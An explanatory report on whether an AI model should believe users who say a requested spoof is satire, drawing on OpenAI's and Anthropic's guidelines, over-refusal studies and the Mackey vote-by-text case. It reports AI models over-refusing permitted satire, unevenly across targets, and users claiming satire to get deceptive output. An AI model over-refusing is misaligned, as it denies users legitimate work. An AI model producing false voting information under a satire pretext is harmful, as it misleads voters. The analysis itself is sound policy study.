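# Should an AI assistant credit a user's claim of satire when the output may circulate without its context?

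## How satire loses its context between the chat and the public

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text, and many products also make images, audio or video. Some people use them to make comedy that would be plainly false if anyone took it seriously, such as an announcement no government made or a speech no politician gave. The user may say the piece is satire, but the assistant usually cannot check this. It also cannot see where the user posts the piece or who copies it afterwards. Whoever decides how the assistant should behave must therefore decide how much weight to give the user's claim.

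### Satire, parody and irony

Satire ridicules people, institutions or habits, mostly through exaggeration and wit, and often to shame people into doing better. Parody imitates the style or format of a work, a person or a type of document to comment on it or mock it. Irony means saying one thing and meaning another, often the opposite, while expecting the listener to notice.

Satire, parody and irony overlap. A comedian who calls a minister a coward on stage is using satire without parody or irony. A singer who sets new words about sandwiches to an old hymn has made a parody, which may have no target. A spoof press release usually combines all three, since the writer copies a ministry's format, mocks the ministry and keeps a serious tone. Taken literally, such a piece is false, and readers get the point only if they know that the author does not mean it. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*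 (1729), for example, recommended in the manner of a sober economist that the Irish poor sell their children as food, so anyone who took it literally thought Swift believed the opposite of what he did.

In 2005, during a forum argument about creationism, Nathan Poe remarked that without a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour, someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Internet users now apply the remark to extreme views in general and call it Poe's law. The adage doesn't measure how often readers make this mistake, but it correctly identifies the problem as the presence or absence of a sign of what the author intended. In this report, "framing" means everything that tells an audience a piece is satire.

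Framing also determines whether the assistant is being honest, at least towards the user. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to act, distinguishes sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true in the first person, from performative ones, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views. A spoof that a user has asked for is performative, so Claude does not lie to the user by writing it. But someone who comes across the spoof later was not part of the chat and may not know it is satire. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to Claude's own assertions, and uses its rules on avoiding harm to address whether Claude should help users with tasks that might deceive other people.

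### What the assistant has to go on

An assistant receives the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any files the user has attached. In an app that another company has built on the model, it also receives that company's instructions, which the user typically does not see. For example, a satirical magazine could build a writing tool for its staff and state in the instructions that they write spoofs all day. Anthropic lets the businesses that build on Claude, which it calls operators, tell Claude to trust what users claim about their occupations, and it wants Claude to treat a user's claim as more or less plausible depending on the setting the operator describes.

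Some products also carry over memories from earlier conversations. OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. In its announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argued that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found several pages of such guidance, under which the model should adjust to a user's history but should not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request.

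A user who has spent months drafting spoofs with the same assistant can look different from one whose first message is a fake election alert. All of this is evidence about the person, though, and the assistant knows almost nothing about where the piece will go beyond what the user mentions. It does not receive the caption, the account name, or the names of the people who will forward the post. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a developer's own software calls the model directly. It states that the assistant cannot know whether any end user exists apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees or does. The software could publish the assistant's text without the request that produced it.

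An assistant can lose context even within the chat. OpenAI noted that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process, and that the system then shortens them, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. If a user explained the satire page at the outset, the assistant may no longer have that explanation an hour later. Even when the explanation remains, Anthropic says Claude "typically cannot verify" what people tell it about themselves or their intentions, though an unverified reason can still make a benign reading of the request more or less likely.

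### Where the framing sits

Satirical framing can appear in three places. It may be only in the chat, as when the user types "this is for my satire page" and nothing in the output reflects it. It may accompany the piece, in a caption, an account name, a reply underneath or a label that the platform adds. Since 2022, X (formerly Twitter) has required parody accounts to identify themselves as parody. Or the framing may be in the piece itself, as an impossible detail, a ridiculous official title, or the word "satire" printed across the picture.

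People pass things on in different ways, and the three kinds of framing do not hold up equally well.

| Where the framing sits | Copying the text or saving the image | Cropping or quoting a part | Taking a screenshot of the post | Reposting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the chat | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Beside the piece | Lost, unless someone copies it too | Usually lost | Kept if it falls within the frame | Mostly kept by the platform's own share button, lost in a fresh upload |
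| Inside the piece | Kept | Depends on the part | Kept if it falls within the frame | Kept |

Framing that exists only in the chat needs no careless reader to lose it. It disappears when the user copies the output, and an audience will have it only if the user supplies it again in some other form. (The exception is a screenshot of the conversation itself with the request showing.)

Framing placed beside the piece lasts longer, and it usually gets lost without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a user posts a spoof notice to a page with an obviously comic name. A follower saves the image and sends it to a family group chat without the page's name, the caption or the replies from people who got the joke. The follower's aunt then receives an official-looking notice from a relative she trusts. A screenshot might have kept the page's name, but probably not the replies, and certainly not the line in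 the account's profile explaining that everything there is invented.

The position of a satire cue within a piece affects whether the cue survives sharing. A disclaimer in the last line or a small stamp in the corner of a picture travels with the file, but a single crop can remove it, and a link preview that displays only the headline leaves it out. A joke built into the premise is much harder to remove, because any excerpt that keeps the main claim also keeps the absurdity. Satire that an ordinary reader can recognise from the piece alone is self-evident satire. Whether a piece qualifies depends on the reader as well as the text, since a detail that residents of a town find absurd may be believable to outsiders.

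The loss of framing when people copy, crop, repost or quote satire can be called stripping. Scholars of social media use a broader term, context collapse, for when several audiences merge into one, so that a remark made for one group reaches another that lacks the background to understand it. Stripping can mislead even a regular reader of the satire page who sees the piece elsewhere.

### The lying user and the stripped satirist

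People can come to believe a false story whether or not the user lied to the assistant. A user who wants a convincing fake may call it satire because the word might get the assistant to comply. Anthropic addresses this when it asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that people are using it "as a shield". In other cases, the user truthfully says the piece is satire and posts it on a satire page with a caption, but someone else then shares it without that context, as has happened to real satirical articles.

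Discussions of the problem easily confuse false claims of satire with honest satire that loses its context, because readers are fooled either way, but the remedies differ. An assistant that could verify every user's purpose perfectly would stop the liars, but people could still share honest satire without its context. A joke written into the text protects the honest satirist's work when strangers forward it, though a determined liar can edit the joke out.

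Responsibility also falls differently. Anthropic reasons that when a user gives false context to get help, most people would agree that at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm shifts to that user. But the honest satirist gave no false context, and the person who forwarded the piece never spoke to the assistant and may have believed it.

Anthropic recommends an exercise that helps to keep the two apart. Claude is to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Take some invented numbers. Of 1,000 people who ask for a certain spoof and call it satire, 20 mean to mislead an audience. The deceiver share, *d*, is then 2 per cent. Of the 980 honest requests, suppose one in ten ends in a piece that reaches an audience without its framing, a stripping rate, *s*, of 10 per cent. That makes 98 stripped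 pieces. If the 20 deceivers all post theirs without framing, 118 of the 1,000 pieces circulate bare, and more than four-fifths of those began with somebody who told the truth. In general the fraction is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*.

If instead 20 per cent of the 1,000 senders are liars and 1 per cent of the honest satirists' pieces lose their context, the balance reverses, with 200 pieces coming from liars and 8 from honest satirists. An assistant that considers only the senders' intent will account for the liars but miss the honest satire that loses its context. A piece without its context does harm only if somebody believes it, which depends very much on what the piece is.

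### Two requests for a satire page

Suppose two users each tell an assistant, "this is for my satire page". In Request A, the user asks for a notice from the local council announcing that pigeons now need parking permits. In Request B, the user asks for a short news alert reporting that polling day has moved to Wednesday, when it is really on Tuesday.

Both requests state the same purpose, and neither claim is verified. Request A would be recognisable as satire almost however the assistant wrote it, because the idea of pigeons parking is absurd. If someone removed the caption and page name, most readers would still see a joke about councils, and a reader who believed the notice might ring the council to complain. In Request B, any joke is in the chat and perhaps on the user's page, not in the text itself. People who saw only the text would read one plausible sentence in the format they rely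 on for urgent news, and anyone who believed it would turn up to vote a day late.

The requests therefore differ in how believable the output is and in how much harm it would do if people believed it. More believable output is not necessarily more harmful. Nearly everyone would believe a deadpan notice that the library will close ten minutes early on Friday, but it would hurt almost no one.

### What the assistant can do

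Given either request, the assistant can comply in full, comply with changes, ask a question or decline. It usually complies in full. OpenAI told its models in 2025 to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

To comply with changes on Request B, the assistant might move the election to the thirty-first of February or attribute the decision to a returning officer who had double-booked the church hall. Or it might put "satire" at the top, which is quicker but less funny. Anthropic limits this option by counting among Claude's possible failings both giving the user a watered-down version without saying why and adding disclaimers that serve no purpose. An assistant that alters the alert should tell the user that it has done so.

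Asking the user is easy, but the assistant learns less from the answer than it may seem, because the answer comes from the same person whose first statement it could not check, and a liar can make one up. Asking "What is the joke here?" is more useful for improving the piece, since most satirists can answer and their answer tends to make it better. OpenAI also wanted its models to avoid trivial clarifying questions, and a question about Request A would surely be one.

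An assistant that declines a request can still offer an alternative. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the assistant refuses the forgery but offers to help appeal the insurer's decision. Similarly, an assistant could decline to write the bare alert and offer a sketch about an election office that keeps losing its calendar. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision also calls for clarification as needed or a safer alternative.

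There are three positions on how to choose among these options, and they lead to different responses to Request B. The first is that the assistant should credit the stated purpose unless something in the conversation counts against it, and so write the alert as asked. The second is that it should judge the output as a stranger would read it, without the caption or the chat, and so decline to write anything that would work as false voting information, whatever the user says it is for. The third is that it should credit the purpose only if the satire is clear from the output itself, and so write an alert about a Wednesday election only if a reader who sees nothing else can tell that it is a joke.

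## The case for taking the user at their word

Under the first position, the assistant gives the user the benefit of the doubt. It writes a spoof for a satire page as it would for a comedian it knew, without asking the user to prove anything. The main text for this view is the section "Assume best intentions" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version).

### The charitable reading

OpenAI gave that section its highest level of authority, so no message in a conversation can override it. When an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should assume that the user means well and wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. It should also weakly assume that the user values kindness and truth. Higher-ranked instructions outweigh these starting assumptions.

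In one example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The user may hope to get away with a crime, or may want to know when company directors can sell their own shares. OpenAI wants the assistant to explain the lawful kind, and it counts a refusal with a lecture about the law as a violation. When a request has both an acceptable and an unacceptable reading, the assistant should assume the acceptable one and not judge the user. It should refuse only when its rules require it to, so a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to answer a list of ethical questions.

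Like the phrase "legal insider trading", a request for a spoof press release can be read as innocent or harmful. But the user has said that the press release is satire, which gives the assistant more information about their intent.

OpenAI's shoplifting example goes further by admitting that trusting users can help wrongdoers. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell someone who claims to run a small shop which methods to look out for. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper and use the answer. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. It classes the abuse as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and handles it through its usage policies, under which OpenAI may take action against the user's account.

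So OpenAI accepts that an unverified purpose can justify answering a request the assistant would otherwise refuse, even though some liars will benefit. But the stated purpose also shapes the content of the answer. The model answer to the shopkeeper lists common shoplifting methods without detailed instructions, which makes it less useful to a thief posing as a shopkeeper. In Request B, the fake alert about polling day, the satirist and the liar would receive the same sentence. The shoplifting example therefore supports crediting a satirical purpose, but it gives less support to writing a bare alert that contains no satire.

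Charity also has limits, since the 2025 text bans some content whatever reason the user gives.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 made faithfulness to human intent the first of five values. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compared the revision with the 18 August version and reported that the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions count, now sits inside that value. To follow an instruction, the model must look beyond the literal words and understand who is trying to achieve what. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

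Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Such a model undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". A model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but the decision stays with the user. The assistant therefore should not decide that a satirist would be better off with a gentler joke, though it could point out that a deadpan alert will look real once somebody copies it.

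The guidance on context also helps users whose history looks earnest. The German technology site KIberblick explained in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the model must distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. Preferences it infers from context never outrank explicit instructions at the same level or above. Somebody who has asked only sober questions about elections for a year can still ask for a joke about one. But these rules are about what the user wants, not whether the user is telling the truth, so a model could correctly understand what a liar wants and provide it.

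Other parts of the revision give more weight to outsiders. 日本時事新聞 reported that, under the new value of care, the model should consider the people who appear in a piece of work and those who use or rely on it. Newsroom America described the value of minimising harm as including the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Under the guidance on context, the model should also consider who will read a text. KIberblick describes an example in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. The rule protects the user's privacy, but following it requires the model to consider readers outside the chat, and a satirist's work has such readers too.

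Mowshowitz, working from a comparison of the old and new texts, found them similar overall in philosophy and practice. But the shoplifting example or the sentence about human misuse may have been reworded or removed, so the 2025 passages are evidence of how OpenAI reasoned then, not necessarily of its current rules.

### Honest users, careless sharers and public debate

The argument for believing the user starts from the likelihood that most people who say they are writing satire are doing so. How far that is true is an empirical matter, but take the invented figure from earlier, a deceiver share of 2 per cent. Refusing all 1,000 requests would stop 20 liars and turn away 980 honest people, or 49 for every liar. On those numbers, refusal is worthwhile only if the average liar's spoof does more than 49 times as much harm as an honest user suffers by going without. In general the threshold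 is

(1 − *d*) / *d*.

Even this overstates the benefit of refusing, because it assumes that a liar gives up when the assistant refuses, when anyone can type a one-line fake alert without help.

The sum leaves out honest satire that later loses its framing. If the assistant has to answer for the 98 stripped pieces in the earlier example as well as the liars' 20, the threshold falls to 980 divided by 118, or about 8:

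(1 − *d*) / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*).

Someone who wants to keep it near 49 needs a reason not to count the 98 against the assistant.

The usual reason for taking the user at their word is that whoever removes the satirical framing is responsible for doing so. If a man cuts the word "satire" off a magazine page and pins the rest to a noticeboard, most people would blame him and not the magazine, and they would be even less likely to blame the company that made the magazine's typesetting software. FIRE, an American free-speech group, takes a similar view of AI when it calls the technology "another medium (or tool) for expression". But FIRE is arguing about what governments may do under the First Amendment, not about whether a company may decline to write something. The comparison with a tool therefore helps to assign blame, but it doesn't give users a right to the assistant's help.

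The man at the noticeboard also knew what he was doing. The follower who forwarded a spoof to a family group chat probably did not, though the result was easy to predict. OpenAI's remedy for misuse, suspending the account of a user who lied to ChatGPT, doesn't cover this case either, because the person who forwards the picture may never have had an account. The argument from responsibility therefore works when someone removes the context deliberately, but only partly when they do so by accident. With these invented numbers, a fair threshold is somewhere between 8 and 49.

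A comedian whose sketch is turned down by one editor can take it to another with different taste, but a widely used assistant that declines a type of joke declines it for everyone who asks. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model that avoids a subject with every user could keep certain opinions out of public debate. It also wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Satire is particularly exposed to such judgements because it deliberately makes false claims about powerful people, so an overcautious model can nearly always find something to object to.

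### What refusals cost

Comedians are among the people best placed to describe what is lost when an assistant doesn't take the user at their word. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to write usable material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. The tools averaged 54.6 on a 0-to-100 index of creative support, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

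Comedians in a study by Mirowski and colleagues said that the models' safety filtering erased minority groups and their perspectives, which they called a form of censorship. Mirowski and colleagues connect the complaint to missing context. Language that would be fine in a comedy club can be classified as abuse by a model that has no information about the performer, the audience or the venue. Many comedians use offensive jokes to mock people more powerful than themselves, and a filter that reacts to the words alone will not distinguish those jokes from abuse.

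The study is dated, since its newest models are from 2023. It also records the opinions of only 20 people, so it can't be used to estimate how often models refuse jokes. The researchers expected complaints about censorship and asked about moderation directly, which makes the complaints less surprising. But the comedians they recruited were probably friendlier to AI than most. Many participants were also unhappy with what the models did write, which was compared to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist", and crediting a comedian's purpose would not have fixed that problem.

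A more recent source on refusal rates is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the Board, as a user based in Australia, asked 10 commercial models for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest, among other things. It then compared requests about places where criticising the authorities is legal, such as Japan, Chile and the United Kingdom, with requests about places that punish it, such as Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China.

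The Oversight Board found that, on average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34 per cent about the restrictive ones. A user in Brisbane was more than twice as likely to get a refusal when the target was a government that punishes its critics, although Thai law does not apply in Brisbane. The Board called these refusals possible "free speech infringements by proxy" and left open whether developers had intended them. In its *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026), the Board also reported that models largely refused to satirise or justify violence, regardless of the country in which the request was set.

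SpeechMap, a public database of how models respond to contentious requests, covers nearly 500 prompt themes, including satire and religious criticism, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test* reported that in early 2025 the models in the database complied with 71.3 per cent of prompts overall, while xAI's Grok 3 complied with 96.2 per cent. Those models are now out of date, but the gap shows how much a user's freedom to joke or argue could depend on which product they used. AIM Research also reported that 10.5 per cent of models complied when asked to argue for outlawing Judaism, compared with 16.1 per cent for Hinduism. Such prompts are not comedy, and many people would want models to refuse both, but models treated the same request differently when only the religion changed.

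None of these figures shows whether assistants protect left-wing politicians more than right-wing ones, or the reverse. Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks have accused AI companies of suppressing conservative views, but AIM Research notes that SpeechMap is not presented as proof of this. To test for bias properly, a researcher would ask for the same spoof twice and change only the politician's party. Anthropic used paired prompts from opposing political sides in its 2025 evaluation of Claude's even-handedness. For satire, the researcher would have to compare the jokes as well as the refusals, because an assistant can comply both times but mock one party savagely and the other affectionately.

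Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant's own rules allow, so measuring it requires reading those rules as well as counting refusals. The Future of Free Speech (2025) examined both the usage policies of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral AI, and their models' responses to prompts.

The refusals in these tests probably had little to do with disbelief. A model that declines to write a limerick about the Thai government does not seem to doubt that the user wants one, so a rule of trusting users might not have changed its answer. The figures support the first position indirectly, by suggesting that models with discretion to be cautious apply that caution unevenly across targets. An assistant that must judge whether each user is really a satirist has more discretion, and it could easily become more suspicious of jokes about some people than about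 others.

### Those who never agreed to the risk

Critics of taking the user at their word say that the user cannot accept the risk on behalf of someone who reads the satire without its context. The user chose to make the joke and the assistant's developer chose to offer the service, but that reader did not agree to take part.

A defender can answer that the public never agreed to human satire either. Newspapers have printed April Fools' spoofs for generations without asking their readers' permission, and every year a few people fall for them. Society tolerates this because the victims usually lose very little, and because a rule that no reader may ever be fooled would end deadpan humour. This answer is convincing for jokes like the pigeon permits, but much less so where a reader could lose money or a vote, because people who accept the risk of falling for a prank have not accepted the risk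 of those losses.

The 2026 Model Spec does not fully settle the question. According to 日本時事新聞, it now requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow. But OpenAI has moved this rule from the highest level to one that users can override, so the permission can apparently come from the user, who is not the one at risk. The rule also mainly covers what a model does while carrying out a task, but the harm from a spoof comes later, when someone else passes it on.

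### Whether scale changes the answer

A busy human ghostwriter might produce 50 spoofs a year, while an assistant might produce a million. At the invented rates used above, about 6 of the ghostwriter's spoofs would circulate without their context, compared with 118,000 of the assistant's. That difference seems like a strong reason for the assistant to be stricter.

An assistant's large number of users is not by itself a reason to refuse requests for satire. If a million people say they are writing satire and 20,000 of them are lying, an assistant that believes them all also helps 980,000 honest people. Harm and benefit grow by the same factor, so the threshold for refusing stays the same. The effects of refusals grow with scale too, which is why OpenAI worried about shutting viewpoints out of public life.

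Scale does matter when a single user asks for many versions. Someone who wants one spoof alert may well run a satire page, but that is probably not the case if they want 300, each naming a different polling station. Taking users at their word allows for this, because it means crediting the stated purpose only until something in the conversation counts against it, and here the request itself does. The 2025 Model Spec also notes that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit generating political messaging at scale.

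A harder problem is that an assistant applies one policy to everybody, and people learn what it is. A human ghostwriter who believes anyone who mentions satire may be deceived by a few clients, but if a popular assistant does the same, users will share the trick on forums within days, and the share of deceivers will rise above 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, the first threshold drops from 49 to 4. The position is therefore most persuasive when few people know about the policy or when lying gains them little, and a developer that adopted it would have to keep checking that these conditions still roughly held. OpenAI recognises the danger elsewhere in the same document, where it refuses tailored political persuasion even to users who say they are the target, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

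### The pigeons and the polling day

Request A is an easy case. The assistant writes the council notice in as officious a tone as it can, without asking for evidence that the satire page exists, and adds a disclaimer only if the user wants one. Refusing would deprive many people of a joke and prevent almost no harm.

By the same reasoning, the assistant should write the alert in Request B as asked, because the user has given an innocent purpose and nothing contradicts it. The claim would be less credible if the user asked the assistant to copy the election office's exact layout and remove anything funny, or asked when to send the alert to reach the most voters. The assistant is also free under the 2026 guidance to raise an overlooked consequence. It could tell the user that the sentence contains no joke and will look like real voting information if anyone copies it, then leave the choice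 to them.

That warning would help a careless satirist but wouldn't stop a liar. OpenAI might not let its models reach that point anyway, since it has also promised not to allow their use for "eroding participation in civic processes", whatever the user's purpose.

The case for complying is weak. The page's followers would lose very little if the alert included a joke, while a voter who believed a version without one could lose their vote. Refusing would not achieve much, though, because a satirist or a liar could type the one-sentence alert themselves. That argument fails if the user wants the alert as a recording in the returning officer's own voice, which few people could make without AI. Listeners would also have even less reason to doubt a recording.

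## The case for judging the output as a stranger would read it

A voter who gets a false alert about polling day doesn't see the conversation in which someone asked for it. Under the second position, the assistant therefore sets aside the user's stated purpose and judges the output as a stranger would if it reached them without context. If the output would be unacceptable then, the assistant declines to write it, however good the user's reason. It can believe everything the user says about the satire page and still decline, because the stranger will read the same text whether or not the user is telling the truth.

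The invented numbers used earlier show how much this could matter. With a deceiver share of 2 per cent and a stripping rate of 10 per cent, 118 of every 1,000 pieces circulate without their framing. Suppose the piece is the polling-day alert, 200 people see each bare copy, half of them take it literally (a belief rate, *b*, of 50 per cent), and one believer in twenty misses the vote as a result. Then 11,800 people believe the alert and 590 of them miss the vote. An assistant that could detect every lie would have turned away the 20 liars and saved 100 of those votes, but the 98 bare copies of honest users' pieces would still have led to the loss of the other 490.

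In general, the expected harm per request is

(*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*) × *n* × *b* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of people who see a bare copy and *h* is the average harm to each person who believes it. The user's stated purpose is evidence about *d* alone, but the assistant's wording can change *b*, and its choice of what to write about can change *h*. The sum does flatter the position in one respect, because it gives liars and honest satirists the same audience. A liar who sends the alert to a list of 50,000 phone numbers will do far more damage than a joke that escapes from a satire page, and then it matters a great deal who is asking.

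### Rules that already disregard the purpose

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to assume good intentions, but under some of its rules the user's reasons count for little. In one example, a user wants a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS. One response describes the group's brutality, says that the assistant does not endorse it, and then supplies the pamphlet. OpenAI marks this as a violation "even with a disclaimer". It does not explain further, but a recruiter could delete the disclaimer and print the rest.

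OpenAI applies a similar rule to what it calls restricted content, which includes detailed instructions for dangerous or illegal acts and sensitive personal data. The assistant may translate or summarise such material if the user pasted it into the chat, but may not add to it. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate.

The rule on tailored political persuasion is closer to the problem of satire, because it also involves a claim that the assistant can't check. A user says he is a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him general arguments for the other side but not build a case around his age and children, since anyone could pose as the person they hoped to manipulate. He may well be telling the truth, but even then he loses little, because he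 still gets the general arguments.

The ban on restricted content is a weak precedent for satire, because a methamphetamine recipe is dangerous whoever has it, while a spoof alert does harm only if somebody believes it. The examples of the pamphlet and the father are better precedents, because anybody can remove the framing from a spoof, as they could remove the disclaimer from the pamphlet, and anybody can claim to be a satirist.

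OpenAI made exceptions for critical and educational work, but one of its examples shows that it wanted the criticism to appear in the answer even when the user had stated an educational purpose. In the example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why such language is harmful. The approved answer identifies the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. The rejected answer gives the same quotation and explains when people used it, but does not criticise it.

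Elsewhere in the document, purpose matters a good deal. The assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but not for someone who says they want to build it. Artistic and historical contexts can justify gore. OpenAI also told the assistant never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it could not question the person who wrote Request B for that purpose. None of these rules mentions satire or false voting information, so extending them to a spoof alert is an argument by analogy.

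The rules probably survived the revision of October 2026. Mowshowitz found the red lines (OpenAI's short list of things its models must never help with) unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. OpenAI's notes on its August and October updates, collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), cover topics such as teenagers, unsupported premises, memory and side effects, but list no change to the rules on extremism, restricted content or tailored persuasion. However, short release notes can omit substantial rewording, so the phrases quoted above are reliable evidence only of what the rules said in 2025.

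One addition does resemble the stranger's view. Mowshowitz quotes a new OpenAI rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation or a test. An explicit instruction can turn this rule off, so what users tell the model still matters, but merely describing the task as unreal no longer justifies carelessness about its outside effects.

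### What companies forbid their users to do

AI companies also publish usage policies, which bind the user rather than the model and depend much more on intent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, in its December 2024 version, bans impersonating someone without explicit disclosure and helping to spread misleading claims about democratic processes, but only when the user does either "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for artistic work. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models (2025) lists impersonation without consent as a form of intentional deception. An honest satirist could comply with either policy, and the spoof could still mislead people after someone else copied it.

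OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 mix the two approaches. They prohibit impersonation, election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. They also prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This last rule depends on the effect on an audience rather than the user's intent.

Social media platforms can look at the post itself, and their rules on satire rely on this. Meta allows some satirical posts on Facebook that would otherwise break its rules, but only if the offending part is what the post mocks or criticises. X, which merged with Grok's developer xAI in 2025, tightened its rules on parody accounts that April. Their names must now start with a word like "parody" or "fake", which a screenshot is more likely to include than a label in the profile. X also bans posts that mislead people about when or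 how to vote.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Model Spec that it leaves some misuse, such as scams and spam, to usage policies because the violation lies in how someone uses the content afterwards, which is hard to prevent through the model's behaviour. The same is true of a spoof, and this is a fair objection to judging the output alone, since the same sentence can be a joke or a fraud depending on how it is used. But enforcement after the event works only for harm that can still be prevented or repaired. Suspending an account after an election doesn't give a vote back to people who stayed home because they believed a false alert.

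### When the text cannot show what the author meant

Poe's law, the adage about parodies of extreme views, is a problem for satirists who imitate well. Suppose a comedian writes a leaflet in the voice of a fanatic, and it matches a real fanatic's leaflet word for word. Readers can't tell the two apart without knowing where each came from, however clever or careful they are. The better the imitation, the less a reader's intelligence helps. The conclusion about identical texts follows from logic alone, but how often people make such mistakes in practice has to be measured.

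If a parody can pass for real extremism, a real extremist can also claim to be joking. The best-documented case is the leaked style guide of the *Daily Stormer*, an American neo-Nazi website, which the journalist Ashley Feinberg published in HuffPost in December 2017. The site's founder, Andrew Anglin, told contributors that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". He recommended a light tone and self-mockery because undisguised hatred puts most people off, and added that the joking was a ploy and that he did want to kill Jews.

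Anglin asked for text that sympathisers would read as sincere and that would make anyone who objected look humourless. An assistant that writes such a piece because the user calls it satire has produced what Anglin asked for, even if the user is a comedian who despises him. The leaked style guide is evidence that at least one group deliberately used irony as cover. But it doesn't show how many of the people who ask an assistant for offensive parody are doing the same, and that number may be very small.

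### The vote-by-text memes

American courts have dealt with a case very close to Request B. Douglass Mackey posted political memes on Twitter under the name Ricky Vaughn and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. On 1 and 2 November, days before the presidential election, he posted two images, one in English and one in Spanish, telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. He also reposted a third. These facts come from the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Mackey* (2025).

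Mackey's profile picture showed his namesake in a red "Make America Great Again" cap, so anyone who saw the original posts had a reason to doubt that the Clinton campaign had made them. But the profile picture was separate from the posted image, and anyone who saved that image and sent it on would have sent it without this clue.

At his trial Mackey said he had found the two images on 4chan, a public message board, and thought that "anyone who saw this would know that you can't vote from home". He hoped the memes would go viral and rile the media and the Clinton campaign, and he denied wanting to stop anyone from voting. This was a troll's defence more than a satirist's, but like a satirist he relied on readers to see that he wasn't serious.

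Another man, who testified under the pseudonym Microchip, had pleaded guilty and admitted posting false voting instructions in the hope that Clinton's supporters would follow them. In a private Twitter group called the War Room, he worried that Trump supporters might fall for the trick too, and another member suggested ways to make it more believable. A voter looking at the two men's posts could not have told which man would later admit that he meant to deceive voters and which would swear that he did not.

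The evidence of actual harm was thin. About 5,000 people texted the number, but that is not a count of people Mackey fooled, because others had circulated the same number and some people may have texted it out of curiosity or suspicion. About 98 per cent of those who texted received an automatic reply explaining that the advertisement had nothing to do with the campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting. Twitter's moderators first found that his post broke no rule, then suspended him after news organisations reported on it.

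In March 2023 a jury convicted Mackey of conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote. The jurors had told the judge more than once that they were not unanimous. The judge sentenced him that October to seven months in prison. The law, Section 241 of the federal criminal code, dates from the period after the Civil War and applies only when two or more people conspire.

On 9 July 2025 the appeal court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal, ruling that the government had not proved that Mackey knowingly joined an agreement with anyone. He had written nothing in the War Room for two weeks before his posts. The group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 of the messages in evidence concerned the scheme, and prosecutors could not show that he had seen any of them. The court explained that posting the memes on his own would not have been a crime under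 Section 241, even if he had meant to stop people voting.

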